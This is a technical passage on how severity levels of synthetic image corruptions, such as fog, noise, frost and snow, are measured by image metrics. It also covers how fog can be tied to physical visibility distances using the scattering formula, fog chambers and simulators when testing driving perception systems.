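MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and equals 1 when the two pictures are identical. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both pictures through a pretrained network and measures the distance between their internal features, so 0 means no difference and higher values mean more damage.

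Gaussian noise at level 1, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.08 on a scale where the maximum pixel value is 1. Ignoring clipping, the mean squared error is therefore 0.0064 and the PSNR is 21.9 dB. Doubling every pixel difference would lower the PSNR by 6 dB.

*Data Quality Matters* (Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues, 2025) describes PSNR as a poor guide to how good a picture looks. SSIM is closer to human perception but sensitive to small misalignments, and LPIPS agrees well with human judgement but takes more computation.

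### How strong the ImageNet-C levels are

Becker and colleagues at Fraunhofer IOSB applied the ImageNet-C operators to COCO photographs and averaged each of the three metrics at every severity level. The table shows PSNR and LPIPS for four corruptions.

| Corruption | Metric | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | PSNR (dB) | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
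| | LPIPS | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.595 | 0.664 |
| Glass blur | PSNR (dB) | 23.5 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| | LPIPS | 0.249 | 0.309 | 0.418 | 0.441 | 0.491 |
| Fog | PSNR (dB) | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| | LPIPS | 0.206 | 0.255 | 0.311 | 0.340 | 0.404 |
| Frost | PSNR (dB) | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| | LPIPS | 0.248 | 0.342 | 0.394 | 0.403 | 0.434 |

Glass blur is milder at level 4 (21.3 dB) than at level 3 (20.9 dB) when measured by PSNR. Level 4 uses larger pixel shifts but one fewer pass over the image.

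Frost shows the same reversal, and even level 5 is slightly milder than level 3. Compared with level 3, level 4 only dims the scene, which offsets some of the brightness that the ice adds. For example, a mid-grey pixel of 0.50 behind ice with a value of 0.80 becomes 0.91 at level 3 and 0.885 at level 4, which is closer to the original 0.50.

SSIM gives the same two reversals as PSNR. LPIPS rises at every step for both corruptions, so whether the levels are in the right order depends on the metric.

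The steps are also uneven. For snow, PSNR drops by 4.0 dB between levels 1 and 2 but by less than 0.1 dB between levels 2 and 3. Fog spans only 2.2 dB from its mildest level to its strongest, compared with 11.7 dB for noise. By this measure, a graph of accuracy against fog level covers only a narrow range of dense fog.

### Comparing corruptions at the same level

At level 1, fog has a PSNR of 13.9 dB and Gaussian noise has 22.3 dB, so the squared error is about seven times as large for fog. By LPIPS, noise is the larger change, at 0.329 compared with 0.206 for fog. Fog changes the brightness of large areas, which lowers PSNR, while LPIPS is more sensitive to the fine pattern that noise adds.

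Matching fog and noise by strength therefore gives contradictory results depending on the metric. By PSNR, the closest match for level 1 fog is level 4 noise, but by LPIPS, the closest match for level 1 noise is level 4 fog.

If a detector's performance drops more at noise level 3 than at fog level 3, the result applies only to those two benchmark settings, not to noise and fog in general. Comparing two detectors on the same corruption at the same level is safer because both receive identical images. Kar and colleagues matched the levels in 3D Common Corruptions to those in ImageNet-C by average SSIM, so matched levels are similar on that measure but may differ in PSNR, LPIPS and difficulty.

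The same level of the same corruption can also differ between software packages. Becker and colleagues measured Gaussian blur in a package for image-quality research, whose developers space the levels by how different they look to people. Level 1 leaves the picture unchanged, and level 4 has a PSNR of 24.2 dB and an LPIPS of 0.300, about the same as level 2 in ImageNet-C (24.3 dB and 0.316). Fog at level 3 in a third package, which imitates camera faults, has an LPIPS of 0.481 and is stronger by that measure than ImageNet-C fog at level 5.

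SSIM values should not be compared across the two packages. The two Gaussian blurs that almost match in PSNR and LPIPS have 1 − SSIM values of 0.202 and 0.009, a 22-fold difference. Such similar blurs should have similar SSIM, so the calculation probably differed between the packages.

Becker and colleagues sort corruptions into 12 groups by origin and main visible effect, to make results from different packages easier to compare. For example, they put brightness under exposure, while ImageNet-C lists it under weather. Severity levels do not match in strength even within a group. By PSNR, frost at level 1 is about as strong as fog at level 3.

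Their software can also translate between scales. A user chooses a metric and supplies clean pictures, and the program measures each package's levels and selects the one closest to a target strength. It can only choose among existing settings, and the result depends on the metric.

### Does a measured change predict lost performance?

Becker and colleagues say their measurements describe how strong a corruption is, not how hard it makes a task. The table supports that caution with a rough comparison between the average PSNR and LPIPS over the five levels and the ResNet-50 errors from the previous section.

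| Corruption | Average PSNR | Average LPIPS | ResNet-50 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 22.1 dB | 0.38 | 73% |
| Gaussian noise | 16.2 dB | 0.50 | 71% |
| Frost | 10.6 dB | 0.36 | 62% |
| Fog | 12.6 dB | 0.30 | 54% |

Glass blur changes the pictures least by PSNR but causes the most errors. LPIPS matches the error ranking much more closely, with only glass blur and noise in the wrong order. Part of the mismatch comes from picture size, because the metrics were measured on COCO photographs and the errors on smaller ImageNet pictures, where the same glass blur is stronger. Four corruptions are also too few to establish a general rule.

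Steinhauser and colleagues tested how closely image-similarity metrics track model performance, using 2,126 street pictures from the driving dataset KITTI. They compressed the pictures in several ways and also used versions recreated in a game engine. Ignoring the sign, the correlation with a YOLO detector's mAP was 0.74 for LPIPS, 0.62 for SSIM and 0.58 for PSNR. For small objects it fell to 0.55, 0.46 and 0.43, so the metrics are least informative about the objects that a driving system is most likely to miss. LPIPS worked better for semantic segmentation, where its correlation with mean intersection over union was 0.87.

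The study's alterations did not include weather. The study also scored each result against the same model's output on the original picture, rather than human labels. It therefore shows how well the metrics predict a change in output, which is not quite the same as a loss of accuracy.

The match is imperfect partly because these metrics take little account of where the damage is. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) found that PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS depend mainly on the size of the damaged area and barely distinguish the foreground from the background. A patch of ice over a pedestrian can therefore score about the same as an equally large patch over the sky.

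Other metrics need no clean original, so they could in principle grade real photographs. Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, tested four of these on ImageNet-C with three classifiers. They compared the average quality score with the average accuracy for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and level. The rank correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.43, where 1 would mean that the metric and accuracy ranked the combinations identically. For individual images, the scores were nearly useless for predicting whether a classifier would be right.

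Drenkow and Unberath then built a score from how confidently CLIP matched a picture to one of the ImageNet categories. Its rank correlation with the classifiers' accuracy was about 0.94 to 0.96. The score works because it depends on whether the object is still recognisable, but it therefore measures how difficult a picture is for CLIP rather than the severity of the weather. It was also much less reliable for single pictures than for averages.

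A simple image statistic such as contrast can fail to predict how much a corruption harms a detector, even when comparing corruptions that look alike. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated smoke and dust with the same kind of optical model. At level 3, the contrast, meaning the typical variation in brightness across a picture, was 0.0475 for smoke and 0.0489 for dust on 20 pictures from HERIDAL, one of their two drone datasets. YOLOv11's recall on HERIDAL was 0.407 in smoke and 0.104 in dust. On SARD, the other dataset, it was 0.391 in smoke and 0.058 in dust. Dust caused a greater loss than smoke in all 18 combinations of detector, dataset and level.

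The haze was also about equally thick, with the scene contributing an average of 25% of the light in smoke and 24% in dust. But the dust is brown instead of grey, patchier, and full of coarse grain, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test these differences separately. The grain adds variation in brightness that doesn't help a detector find people, so the people in the dust may have been fainter than the matching contrast figures suggest.

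### Attempts to anchor the levels

Some researchers choose severity levels by their effect on models. Zhuo and colleagues used three levels, selected to avoid performance drops so large that comparisons would become unreliable. Models that all fail completely cannot be ranked. But if a model still works at the top level, that is partly because of how the level was chosen, and it is little evidence of how the model would perform in heavy snowfall.

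Vinaykumar and Kamasani tie the levels to the picture instead. For each corruption in AegisBench, they declare in advance a statistic, such as average brightness for low light or contrast for smoke, and the direction it should move. They check that its average over 20 fixed pictures moves in that direction from each level to the next. Eight of the nine corruptions pass. The ninth, rain, has no suitable statistic, because its streaks add edges while the accompanying haze blurs them. They rely instead on the program's settings, such as 120, 350 and 800 streaks per million pixels, and on inspecting the pictures by eye.

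The check shows that corruption is stronger on average at a higher level, as measured by a declared statistic, and anyone can repeat it. Individual images may not follow that order, and the result depends on the statistic chosen. ImageNet-C frost, for example, would fail the check with PSNR but pass with LPIPS.

Even when the statistic moves in the same direction at each level, the steps can be very unequal. In the corruption that imitates sunlight glinting on water, the share of fully saturated pixels rises from 1.2% to 1.8% and then to 19%. A detector also does not necessarily get worse at each level. On HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN had a recall of 0.697 at glare level 1 and 0.706 at level 2, although this difference is well within the uncertainty of the test.

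The same level can also be harder on one dataset than on another. AegisBench scales motion blur to picture size, so at level 3 the blur is 100 pixels long on a HERIDAL picture and 16 pixels long on a much smaller SARD picture. Most people in both datasets occupy boxes roughly 32 to 96 pixels across, so the HERIDAL blur can smear a person over more than their own width. At level 3, YOLOv11's recall was 0.003 on HERIDAL and 0.478 on SARD.

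*CrowdCC* largely avoids this problem by setting the blur length relative to the typical distance between neighbouring heads. At the highest of its three levels, the blur covers a quarter of that distance, which is about 4 pixels in one of its datasets and 9 in another.

*CrowdCC* also checks its synthetic rain and snow against real weather. It compares photographs labelled as rain or snow in the training set of JHU-Crowd++, a crowd-counting dataset, with clear ones to find statistics that distinguish them. It uses contrast and colour saturation for rain, and brightness and colour saturation for snow. At every severity level, the synthetic images must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real rain or snow photographs on these statistics.

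This rules out some obvious errors, such as snow that makes a scene far whiter than most real snow does. But a picture could pass with flakes of the wrong size, shape and distance from the camera, because the check uses only two statistics. The percentile limits also leave out the most extreme real pictures, which may be the ones that matter most for an operating limit.

*CrowdCC* warns that its levels do not represent equal strength or difficulty across corruptions. The strongest defocus raised the average counting error by 182%, while a cast shadow raised it by 11.5%, averaged over its three levels. The paper also did not test whether models that do well in synthetic rain and snow do well in real rain and snow. Its real photographs are labelled by type of weather but include no measurement of it, so they cannot be used to convert a level into millimetres of rain per hour or metres of visibility.

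## How is fog expressed as a visibility distance?

Fog is easier to express in a physical unit than snow, frost or noise. Meteorologists already measure it as a visibility distance in metres, and a short optical formula relates that distance to the brightness of each pixel.

### From droplets to metres

Fog droplets scatter part of the light from an object out of the line of sight, and they scatter daylight from other directions into the camera.

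Each thin slice of fog removes the same fraction of the light that reaches it, and the extinction coefficient β is that fraction per metre. With β at 0.03, about 97% of the light survives the first metre, 97% of the remainder survives the second, and so on. Over a distance *d*, the surviving share is

$$t=e^{-\beta d}$$

Each slice also adds light. A slice of thickness *dz* at distance *z* scatters an amount β*A dz* towards the camera, where *A* is the airlight, the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. Only a share of this light gets through the fog between the slice and the camera, so the total added over the whole distance is

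$$\int_0^d \beta A\,e^{-\beta z}\,dz=A\,(1-e^{-\beta d})=A\,(1-t)$$

The camera therefore records a mixture of the clear scene *R* and the airlight:

$$I=R\,t+A\,(1-t)$$

Kar and colleagues used this formula for the fog in 3D Common Corruptions. Fog adds the same amount of light to two objects at the same distance, so the added light cancels out when one object's brightness is subtracted from the other's. The difference in brightness shrinks to a fraction *t* of its original size, so *t* also measures how much contrast remains.

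The meteorological optical range (MOR) is the distance at which *t* falls to 5%. Khastgir gives the formal definition in PAS 1883: the length of path that reduces the light in a parallel beam from an incandescent lamp, at a colour temperature of 2,700 K, to 5% of its original value. Setting *t* to 0.05 gives

$$e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{MOR}}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{MOR}=\frac{\ln 20}{\beta}\approx\frac{3.0}{\beta}$$

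A visibility of 100 metres corresponds to a β of about 0.03 per metre. The table applies this to a dark coat (pixel value 0.20) in front of a pale wall (0.80), with an airlight of 0.90.

| Distance | Contrast kept | Coat | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 25 m | 47% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 50 m | 22% | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.03 |
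| 200 m | 0.25% | 0.898 | 0.900 | 0.0015 |

An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels. At 100 metres the coat and the wall still differ by about eight levels, which a computer can measure easily if the image has little noise. At 200 metres they differ by less than one level, so rounding can erase the difference.

*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) describes the 5% threshold as the lowest contrast that people can identify. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 metres, which means a β of at least 0.003. A French road standard cited in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) counts only visibility below 400 metres as fog.

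### Adding measured fog to clear pictures

To apply the formula, a program needs the distance to the object at every pixel. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, obtained these distances for Cityscapes, whose cameras recorded each street as a stereo pair. The depth maps that come with the dataset have large holes and errors, so most of the work in making Foggy Cityscapes went into repairing them:

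1. The program converts the shift of each point between the left and right pictures into a depth, and rejects points whose colours do not match.
2. It divides the picture into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fits a flat surface to the depths in each patch that has enough good ones.
3. It gives every other patch the surface of a nearby patch with a similar colour.
4. It converts depth into distance from the camera and calculates *t* for each pixel.
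5. It smooths *t* while preserving the edges in the photograph, then mixes the scene with an airlight value taken from the picture, ideally from the sky.

For Foggy Cityscapes, Sakaridis and colleagues used β values of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, which correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on this dataset and found that it lost 17% of its clear-air score at a visibility of 600 metres, which does not count as fog under the French road standard, and almost half at 150 metres.

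Sakaridis and colleagues also retrained a segmentation network at each fog density and tested each version at all the other densities. Each version performed fairly steadily in fog up to the density it had trained on, then got worse in thicker fog. When fog levels are given in physical units, a developer can see which part of the operating range the training covered.

Later studies simulated fog at other visibilities. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) used 30, 50 and 75 metres on KITTI, and simulated the fog because recordings of real fog usually have no visibility labels. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* covers seven visibilities from 750 to 30 metres. The same drop in visibility increases β more when the fog is already dense. Going from 750 to 375 metres adds 0.004 to β, while going from 40 to 30 metres adds 0.025, so a test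 needs closely spaced visibilities at the dense end.

### Fog in a simulator

A driving simulator provides the exact distance to everything it draws, so its depth maps don't need repair. For *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) recorded 666 scenes of 20 seconds each in the CARLA simulator. They saved every camera and laser-scanner frame in one clear version and three foggy ones, with β values of 0.018, 0.030 and 0.060 per metre, which correspond to visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres.

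One YOLOv8 detector was trained on clear images to find cars, vans and trucks, and a separate one was trained for each fog density. The table shows mAP at an intersection-over-union (IoU) threshold of 0.5, and recall.

| Visibility | mAP, trained on clear pictures | Recall | mAP, trained on this fog | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.692 | 0.623 | – | – |
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.558 | 0.693 | 0.638 |
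| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.440 | 0.716 | 0.673 |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.253 | 0.647 | 0.591 |

At a visibility of 50 metres, the detector trained on clear images scored 61% lower than it did in clear air. The detector trained on that fog, with the same camera and type of network, scored only 7% below the clear-air result. The drop in performance at 50 metres therefore depends on the images used for training.

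Panwar and colleagues labelled vehicles up to 100 metres away. They attribute the fog-trained detector's lower score at 50 metres' visibility to the vehicles more than 50 metres away, which the fog hides. But its recall was only 8 percentage points lower than at 100 metres' visibility, so either few labelled vehicles were beyond the nominal visibility distance, or the detector found some of those that were.

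The second explanation is possible in a simulator. A vehicle 75 metres away keeps about 1% of its contrast, or at most three brightness levels. This faint outline survives because the fog formula adds no sensor noise and the dataset stores its pictures without compression losses. In a real camera, noise of the same size could hide it. Panwar and colleagues advise checking results from the dataset against real measurements before applying them to real fog.

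They also tested programs that remove fog before detection. At 50 metres, a simple method from 2009 raised mAP from 0.272 to 0.438. A modern network they fine-tuned on FogDrive produced pictures much closer to the clear originals, with a PSNR of 22.8 dB instead of 12.6 dB. However, the detector did worse on those pictures. Training on fog was better than removing it at all three densities.

### Where the formula goes wrong

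Contrast falls exponentially with distance, so an error in the depth map gives an object the wrong amount of fog. When visibility is 50 metres, an object 30 metres away should keep 17% of its contrast, but if the depth map puts it at 20 metres, the program leaves it with 30%. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018) reports two such faults in Foggy Cityscapes. Fog blurs across the edge between a near object and a far one, and colour patterns from the photograph show up in the fog. The paper's method reduces both faults by using hand-drawn object outlines to guide the repair of the depth map.

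Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) avoided these faults in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* by adding fog to rendered street scenes with exact depth. They also point out that the formula needs the distance along the line of sight, while driving datasets usually give depth measured straight ahead from the image plane, and that the two are easy to confuse. At the edge of a picture with a 100-degree field of view, an object at a depth of 50 metres is 78 metres away. At a visibility of 100 metres it should keep 10% of its contrast, but a program that used depth instead of distance would leave it 22%.

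The original photograph can also be unsuitable for adding fog. Fog added to a photograph of a sunny street leaves sharp shadows that real fog would soften, so Sakaridis and colleagues kept only 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled Cityscapes pictures for their high-quality set. Hahner and colleagues found that under a cloudless sky, their program sometimes chose blue as the airlight colour, which made the fog bluish.

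Real fog is often patchy, but the formula uses a single β for the whole path. An object 100 metres away keeps 5% of its contrast in even fog with a β of 0.03, and also when a bank of fog with a β of 0.06 extends 50 metres ahead of the camera. An object 50 metres away keeps 22% in the even fog but only 5% through the bank. A roadside visibility sensor could be correct at its own position and still give the wrong visibility for a car further along the road.

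The assumption of a single airlight value fails at night because headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly, with a glow around each lamp and a bright veil in front of the car. In *Nighttime Visibility Analysis and Estimation Method in the Presence of Dense Fog*, Gallen, Cord and colleagues defined a separate visibility index for night fog and used the veil from a car's own headlamps to detect the fog. Half of FogDrive's scenes are at night, but their fog comes from the same formula as the daytime fog, so the fog around lights may look wrong even though β is correct.

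Light from a car's own headlights crosses the fog twice, once on its way to an object and once on its way back to the camera. Cassanelli, Cattini and Rovati (2026), in *On the effectiveness of the Meteorological Optical Range for representing visibility*, therefore add the two distances. When visibility is 100 metres, light from the headlights that reflects off a pedestrian 50 metres away travels 100 metres and loses 95% of its strength, whereas daylight reflected by the same pedestrian loses 78% over the 50 metres to the camera.

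The exponential law treats scattered light as lost. In dense fog, however, some of the light that droplets scatter several times still reaches the camera from a slightly different direction, which spreads bright objects into halos. Cassanelli and colleagues call the law a coarse approximation when light scatters this much.

### Can ImageNet-C fog be converted to metres?

In ImageNet-C, the scene's share of each pixel is 1/(1 + *a*), where *a* is the fog strength, if the brightest pixel in the photograph is 1. Setting this equal to *t* in the scattering formula gives the visibility at which an object at distance *d* would keep the same contrast:

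$$\mathrm{MOR}=\frac{d\,\ln 20}{\ln(1+a)}$$

The answer depends on the distance, which the ImageNet-C program does not use.

| Distance to the object | Level 1 | Level 2 | Levels 3 and 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 16 m | 14 m | 12 m | 11 m |
| 10 m | 33 m | 27 m | 24 m | 22 m |
| 50 m | 163 m | 136 m | 120 m | 108 m |
| 200 m | 654 m | 545 m | 478 m | 432 m |

In a single picture at level 5, a pedestrian 5 metres away has the contrast that real fog would give at a visibility of 11 metres, while a lorry 200 metres away has the contrast it would give at a visibility of 432 metres. Real, uniform fog could not produce both. The conversion also ignores the cloud texture.

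For objects at one known distance, the table allows a rough comparison. It also shows that the scale is narrow. At any distance, visibility at level 1 is only 1.5 times that at level 5, whereas the fog in Foggy Cityscapes covers a twelvefold range.

Matching pictures by an image-quality metric is an unreliable way to convert fog severity levels into visibility distances. FogDrive's pictures have an average PSNR of 14.0 dB at a visibility of 165 metres, 12.9 dB at 100 metres and 11.6 dB at 50 metres. These figures are within 0.2 dB of those that Becker and colleagues measured for ImageNet-C fog at levels 1, 2 and 5, but this does not establish that level 2 means 100 metres. ImageNet-C consists of everyday photographs, while FogDrive consists of simulated streets, half of them at night. PSNR also averages over the whole picture, so two pictures can have the same PSNR even if fog hides distant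 cars in one and nearby pedestrians in the other.

A developer could instead look for the visibility at which a detector gets the same score as it does on level 2 of the ImageNet-C fog. That figure would hold only for the detector and images used to find it. Generating new fog from a depth map with a chosen β, rather than using the ImageNet-C fog, is a simpler way to get a limit in metres.

### Checking a published calibration

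A visibility distance given for a severity setting is useful only if the two are consistent. In their study of a driving model at NVIDIA, Priyadershi and Frtunikj used fog settings of 0.3 and 0.7, which they equate with visibilities of about 500 and 100 metres. They name a standard scattering model and describe the settings as scattering coefficients calibrated to meteorological standards. The paper gives no formula, unit or source for the distances, and it does not explain the calibration.

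The settings 0.3 and 0.7 cannot be values of β in 1/metre, because they would then mean visibilities of about 10 and 4 metres. Changing the unit does not solve the problem, because visibilities of 500 and 100 metres require β values of 0.006 and 0.030, which differ by a factor of 5, while the settings differ by a factor of 2.3. If β is proportional to the setting and 0.3 stands for 500 metres, then 0.7 stands for 214 metres, not 100.

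The settings would fit the stated visibilities better if they were the fog's share of the picture at some fixed distance. Shares of 30% and 70% at 50 metres correspond to visibilities of 420 and 124 metres, close to the stated figures. But this is a guess, and it conflicts with the description of the settings as coefficients. If the program applied the same share to every pixel, the pictures, like those in ImageNet-C, would have no single visibility distance.

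Readers can treat the two settings as a lighter and a heavier fog, but cannot interpolate between them, for example by assigning a visibility to a setting of 0.5. The study's results for heavy fog are also not evidence about a visibility of 100 metres. To establish what visibility each setting represents, the researchers would need to publish β, the airlight and the distances they used.

### Fog chambers

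In a fog chamber, engineers can set the visibility and measure it. The French public agency Cerema runs one in Clermont-Ferrand that is 30 metres long, 5.5 metres wide and about 2 metres high. High-pressure nozzles produce water droplets similar in size to those of natural fog. An instrument called a transmissometer sends light along a known path and measures the share *T* that arrives, from which operators calculate the visibility:

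$$\mathrm{MOR}=\frac{L\,\ln 20}{-\ln T}$$

*L* is the length of the path. If half the light gets through 10 metres of fog, for example, the visibility is 43 metres. According to *Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions*, the chamber covers visibilities from 10 to 1,000 metres. Operators can keep the visibility steady by adding water, or fill the chamber with dense fog and let it clear. In one recording described in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, visibility rose from about 10 to more than 300 metres in roughly ten minutes, so a single run can test a sensor across a wide range of visibilities.

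Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*, put a test car in this chamber with its high beams on. They placed three pedestrian mannequins, traffic signs, a tyre and a second car in front of it. They judged the images by eye and by their contrast, without running a detector.

| Visibility | Lighting | What the standard camera showed |
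|---|---|---|
| 30–40 m | The test car's high beams | Only retroreflective objects, such as the construction sign |
| 50–60 m | The same, plus an oncoming car's high beams | Nothing in front of or close to the oncoming car |

All of these objects stood within the length of the chamber, and so closer than the measured visibility. Light from a headlight has to cross the fog twice, which helps to explain the first result. At a visibility of 35 metres, a mannequin 20 metres away would keep 18% of its contrast in daylight, but only 3% of the headlight's light it reflects would survive the trip out and back. In the second case the view was worse even though the fog was thinner, because fog lit by the oncoming car hid everything near the car and would have hidden a pedestrian crossing in front of it.

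A second camera did better in the same fog. It sends out short laser pulses and opens its shutter only when light returns from a chosen distance, which excludes most of the light scattered by nearer fog. At a visibility of 30 to 40 metres, it showed the mannequins at the far end of the chamber.

Bijelic and colleagues also moved three test panels away from the car. The panels reflected 5%, 50% and 90% of the light. In denser fog the bright panel looked darker and the dark one brighter, as the formula predicts. But they needed a separate coefficient for the added light to fit the measurements, because the headlights did not fully light the panels. The loss of contrast was the same, within the margin of error, for droplets with mean diameters of 2 and 6 micrometres. This is some evidence that visibility alone, without droplet size, is enough to describe how fog affects a camera.

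In *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, Segonne and Duthon (2023) filmed 100 people with different clothes and accessories walking through a street scene in the Cerema chamber, in clear air, medium fog and dense fog. They then used the scattering formula to add fog of matching visibility to the clear pictures, and compared how well the YOLOv3 detector found the pedestrians in the chamber fog and the computed fog. The results differed by less than 10% in every comparison.

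This is good evidence that the formula works for a pedestrian detector in daylight at short range. The scene was only 18 metres long, so the experiment did not test whether computed fog is equally accurate at 60 or 100 metres, where small errors in β have a larger effect. Segonne and Duthon compared detection scores rather than pixels, which is more relevant to a safety engineer, although other detectors may respond to different details.

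Smaller chambers allow finer control of the lighting. *SynFog* (2024) describes a glass box 1.5 metres long, lit by lamps in the dark, and reproduces it in rendering software to check its simulated fog. Cassanelli and colleagues placed a black-and-white target one metre from a camera and moved a lamp around it in steps of 5 degrees, while a laser measured the visibility independently. They found that the angle of the light can change the target's contrast substantially. MOR does not depend on the lighting, so two scenes with the same MOR can produce very different camera images.

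### Visibility and a detector's range

A visibility of 100 metres does not mean that a detector can find pedestrians up to 100 metres away. The 5% in the definition refers to the loss of contrast in the air. How much contrast a detector needs, and how much the object had to begin with, are separate matters. If an object differs from its background by *C*₀ in clear air and the detector needs a difference of at least *c*, the fog limits the range to

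$$d_{\max}=\mathrm{MOR}\times\frac{\ln(C_0/c)}{\ln 20}$$

The required differences in the next table are invented, but they show how far the range can move at a visibility of 100 metres.

| Object and background | Detector needs 0.10 | Detector needs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark coat, pale wall (*C*₀ = 0.60) | 60 m | 113 m |
| Grey coat, grey road (*C*₀ = 0.15) | 14 m | 67 m |

Training changes the contrast that a detector needs, which may explain the gap between the two sets of FogDrive results. Camera noise raises the contrast needed. An object's size also limits detection, regardless of fog. In FogDrive's images, a car 1.8 metres wide covers only about 10 pixels at 100 metres.

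The range also differs for other sensors. PAS 1883 notes that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use wavelengths people can see, so a limit in metres of MOR set for a laser scanner or thermal camera needs separate evidence.

To state a fog limit for a camera system, a developer has to measure the share of pedestrians the system detects at each distance, separately for each visibility and for day and night. The developer then compares the distance at which that share becomes too low with the car's stopping distance.

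## What do snow, frost, glass blur and noise correspond to in a working camera?

Visibility distance measures the severity of fog in metres. It captures only part of what snow does to an image, and it does not apply to frost, glass blur or noise. Those arise at the glass or in the sensor, and each needs its own measurement.

### Snow classes and snowfall rate

Distant falling snowflakes form a pale haze in the image, and near ones appear as bright streaks. Snow on the ground hides lane markings and kerbs, and snow on the lens or windscreen blocks the view.

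In PAS 1883, Khastgir grades snowfall by how far a person can see when snow alone limits the view. Snow is light if visibility exceeds 1 km, moderate between 0.5 and 1 km, and heavy below 0.5 km. These classes measure only the haze-like loss of contrast that snow causes. If the fog formula also holds for snow, an object 100 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast at a visibility of 1 km and 55% at 0.5 km. The heavy class has no lower limit, so it also includes a visibility of 50 metres, at which the same object would keep less than 1% of its contrast.

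PAS 1883 lists snow and ice on the road separately, as surface conditions. Its example trial in a London park allowed only shallow snow on the ground and no ice. According to a note in the specification, meaningful snowfall rates are hard to define, and the rate at which snow builds up on surfaces may matter more.

Visibility is a poor guide to snowfall rate. In *The estimation of snowfall rate using visibility*, Rasmussen, Vivekanandan and colleagues (1999) compared the two over two winters, with the rate expressed as melted water. For the same rate, visibility typically varied by a factor of 3 to 10, mainly because snow particles differ in fall speed and in area relative to mass. For the same extinction coefficient, visibility could also be more than twice as great at night as by day, so snow that counts as moderate by day may count as light after dark. A developer setting a limit for the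 veil would therefore do better to measure the extinction coefficient with an instrument than to rely on an observer's estimate of visibility.

Aviation shows why snowfall rate matters separately from visibility. *The Hotplate Snowgauge*, by Rasmussen, Hallett and colleagues, reports that snow classed as light by visibility can fall at more than 2.5 mm of melted water per hour. Five major de-icing accidents occurred at 2.5 mm/h. A lens, like a wing, collects the snow that lands on it, so a limit based on visibility alone could miss the conditions that cover a lens fastest.

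### Simulating snow from a snowfall rate

von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann, in *Simulating Photo-realistic Snow and Fog on Existing Images*, add snow to street photographs using a snowfall rate *R* in millimetres per hour. Their program works as follows:

1. It converts the rate into the mass of snow in the air, which is 0.47*R* grams per cubic metre for ordinary snow and 0.30*R* for dense snow.
2. It divides this mass by the average mass of a flake to get the number of flakes, and scatters them at random through a box in front of the camera.
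3. It draws each flake's diameter *D* from a distribution proportional to *e*^(−Λ*D*), where Λ = 22.9*R*^(−0.45) per centimetre. The average diameter is 1/Λ, or 0.44 mm at 1 mm/h and 0.90 mm at 5 mm/h.
4. It places the flakes in a three-dimensional reconstruction of the street, so that a parked car hides the flakes behind it.
5. It draws the flakes at about 30 moments within one exposure and averages the results, which turns moving flakes into streaks.

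When snow is too far away to show as separate flakes, the program treats it as a loss of light. The paper gives the average mass of a flake as 0.2 g, the mass of a water drop about 7 mm across. This is probably an error for 0.2 mg. At 1 mm/h, the smaller mass gives about 2,350 flakes per cubic metre, while the printed mass gives only two. Anyone who reuses the method should check the value in the code.

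Even with a correct snowfall rate, the image also depends on the vehicle's speed and the exposure time. During the program's default exposure of 16.7 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h moves 23 cm, while a flake falling at 1 m/s moves less than 2 cm. The same snowfall therefore leaves much longer streaks in images taken from a moving car than from a parked one. Test results for near flakes should be reported with the speed and exposure time as well as the snowfall rate.

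von Bernuth and colleagues compared their snow with real photographs by eye. They also ran a detector on 468 KITTI pictures under 69 combinations of snow and fog, and its average precision fell from 70.5% to 3.7%. That drop comes from snow and fog together, and they attribute much of it to the fog, so it is not a measure of what snow alone does.

ImageNet-C's snow levels cannot be converted to visibility distances. Besides adding flakes, the program changes a grey value *x* to 1.1*x* + 0.1 at level 1 and to 1.225*x* + 0.225 at level 5. Both formulas increase the difference between two greys as long as the lighter one stays below pure white, whereas real falling snow reduces it.

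Other camera simulations also lack a physical scale. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) puts 6,000 moving particles in the camera's view without deriving that number from a snowfall rate. *Event-Based De-Snowing for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds haze and recorded snowflakes separately but leaves out the car's motion, which makes real flakes seem to fly towards the camera. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for systems that estimate motion and depth, gives each flake a three-dimensional path. Its snow touches about 60% of the pixels, and its strength is set by SSIM instead of a snowfall rate.

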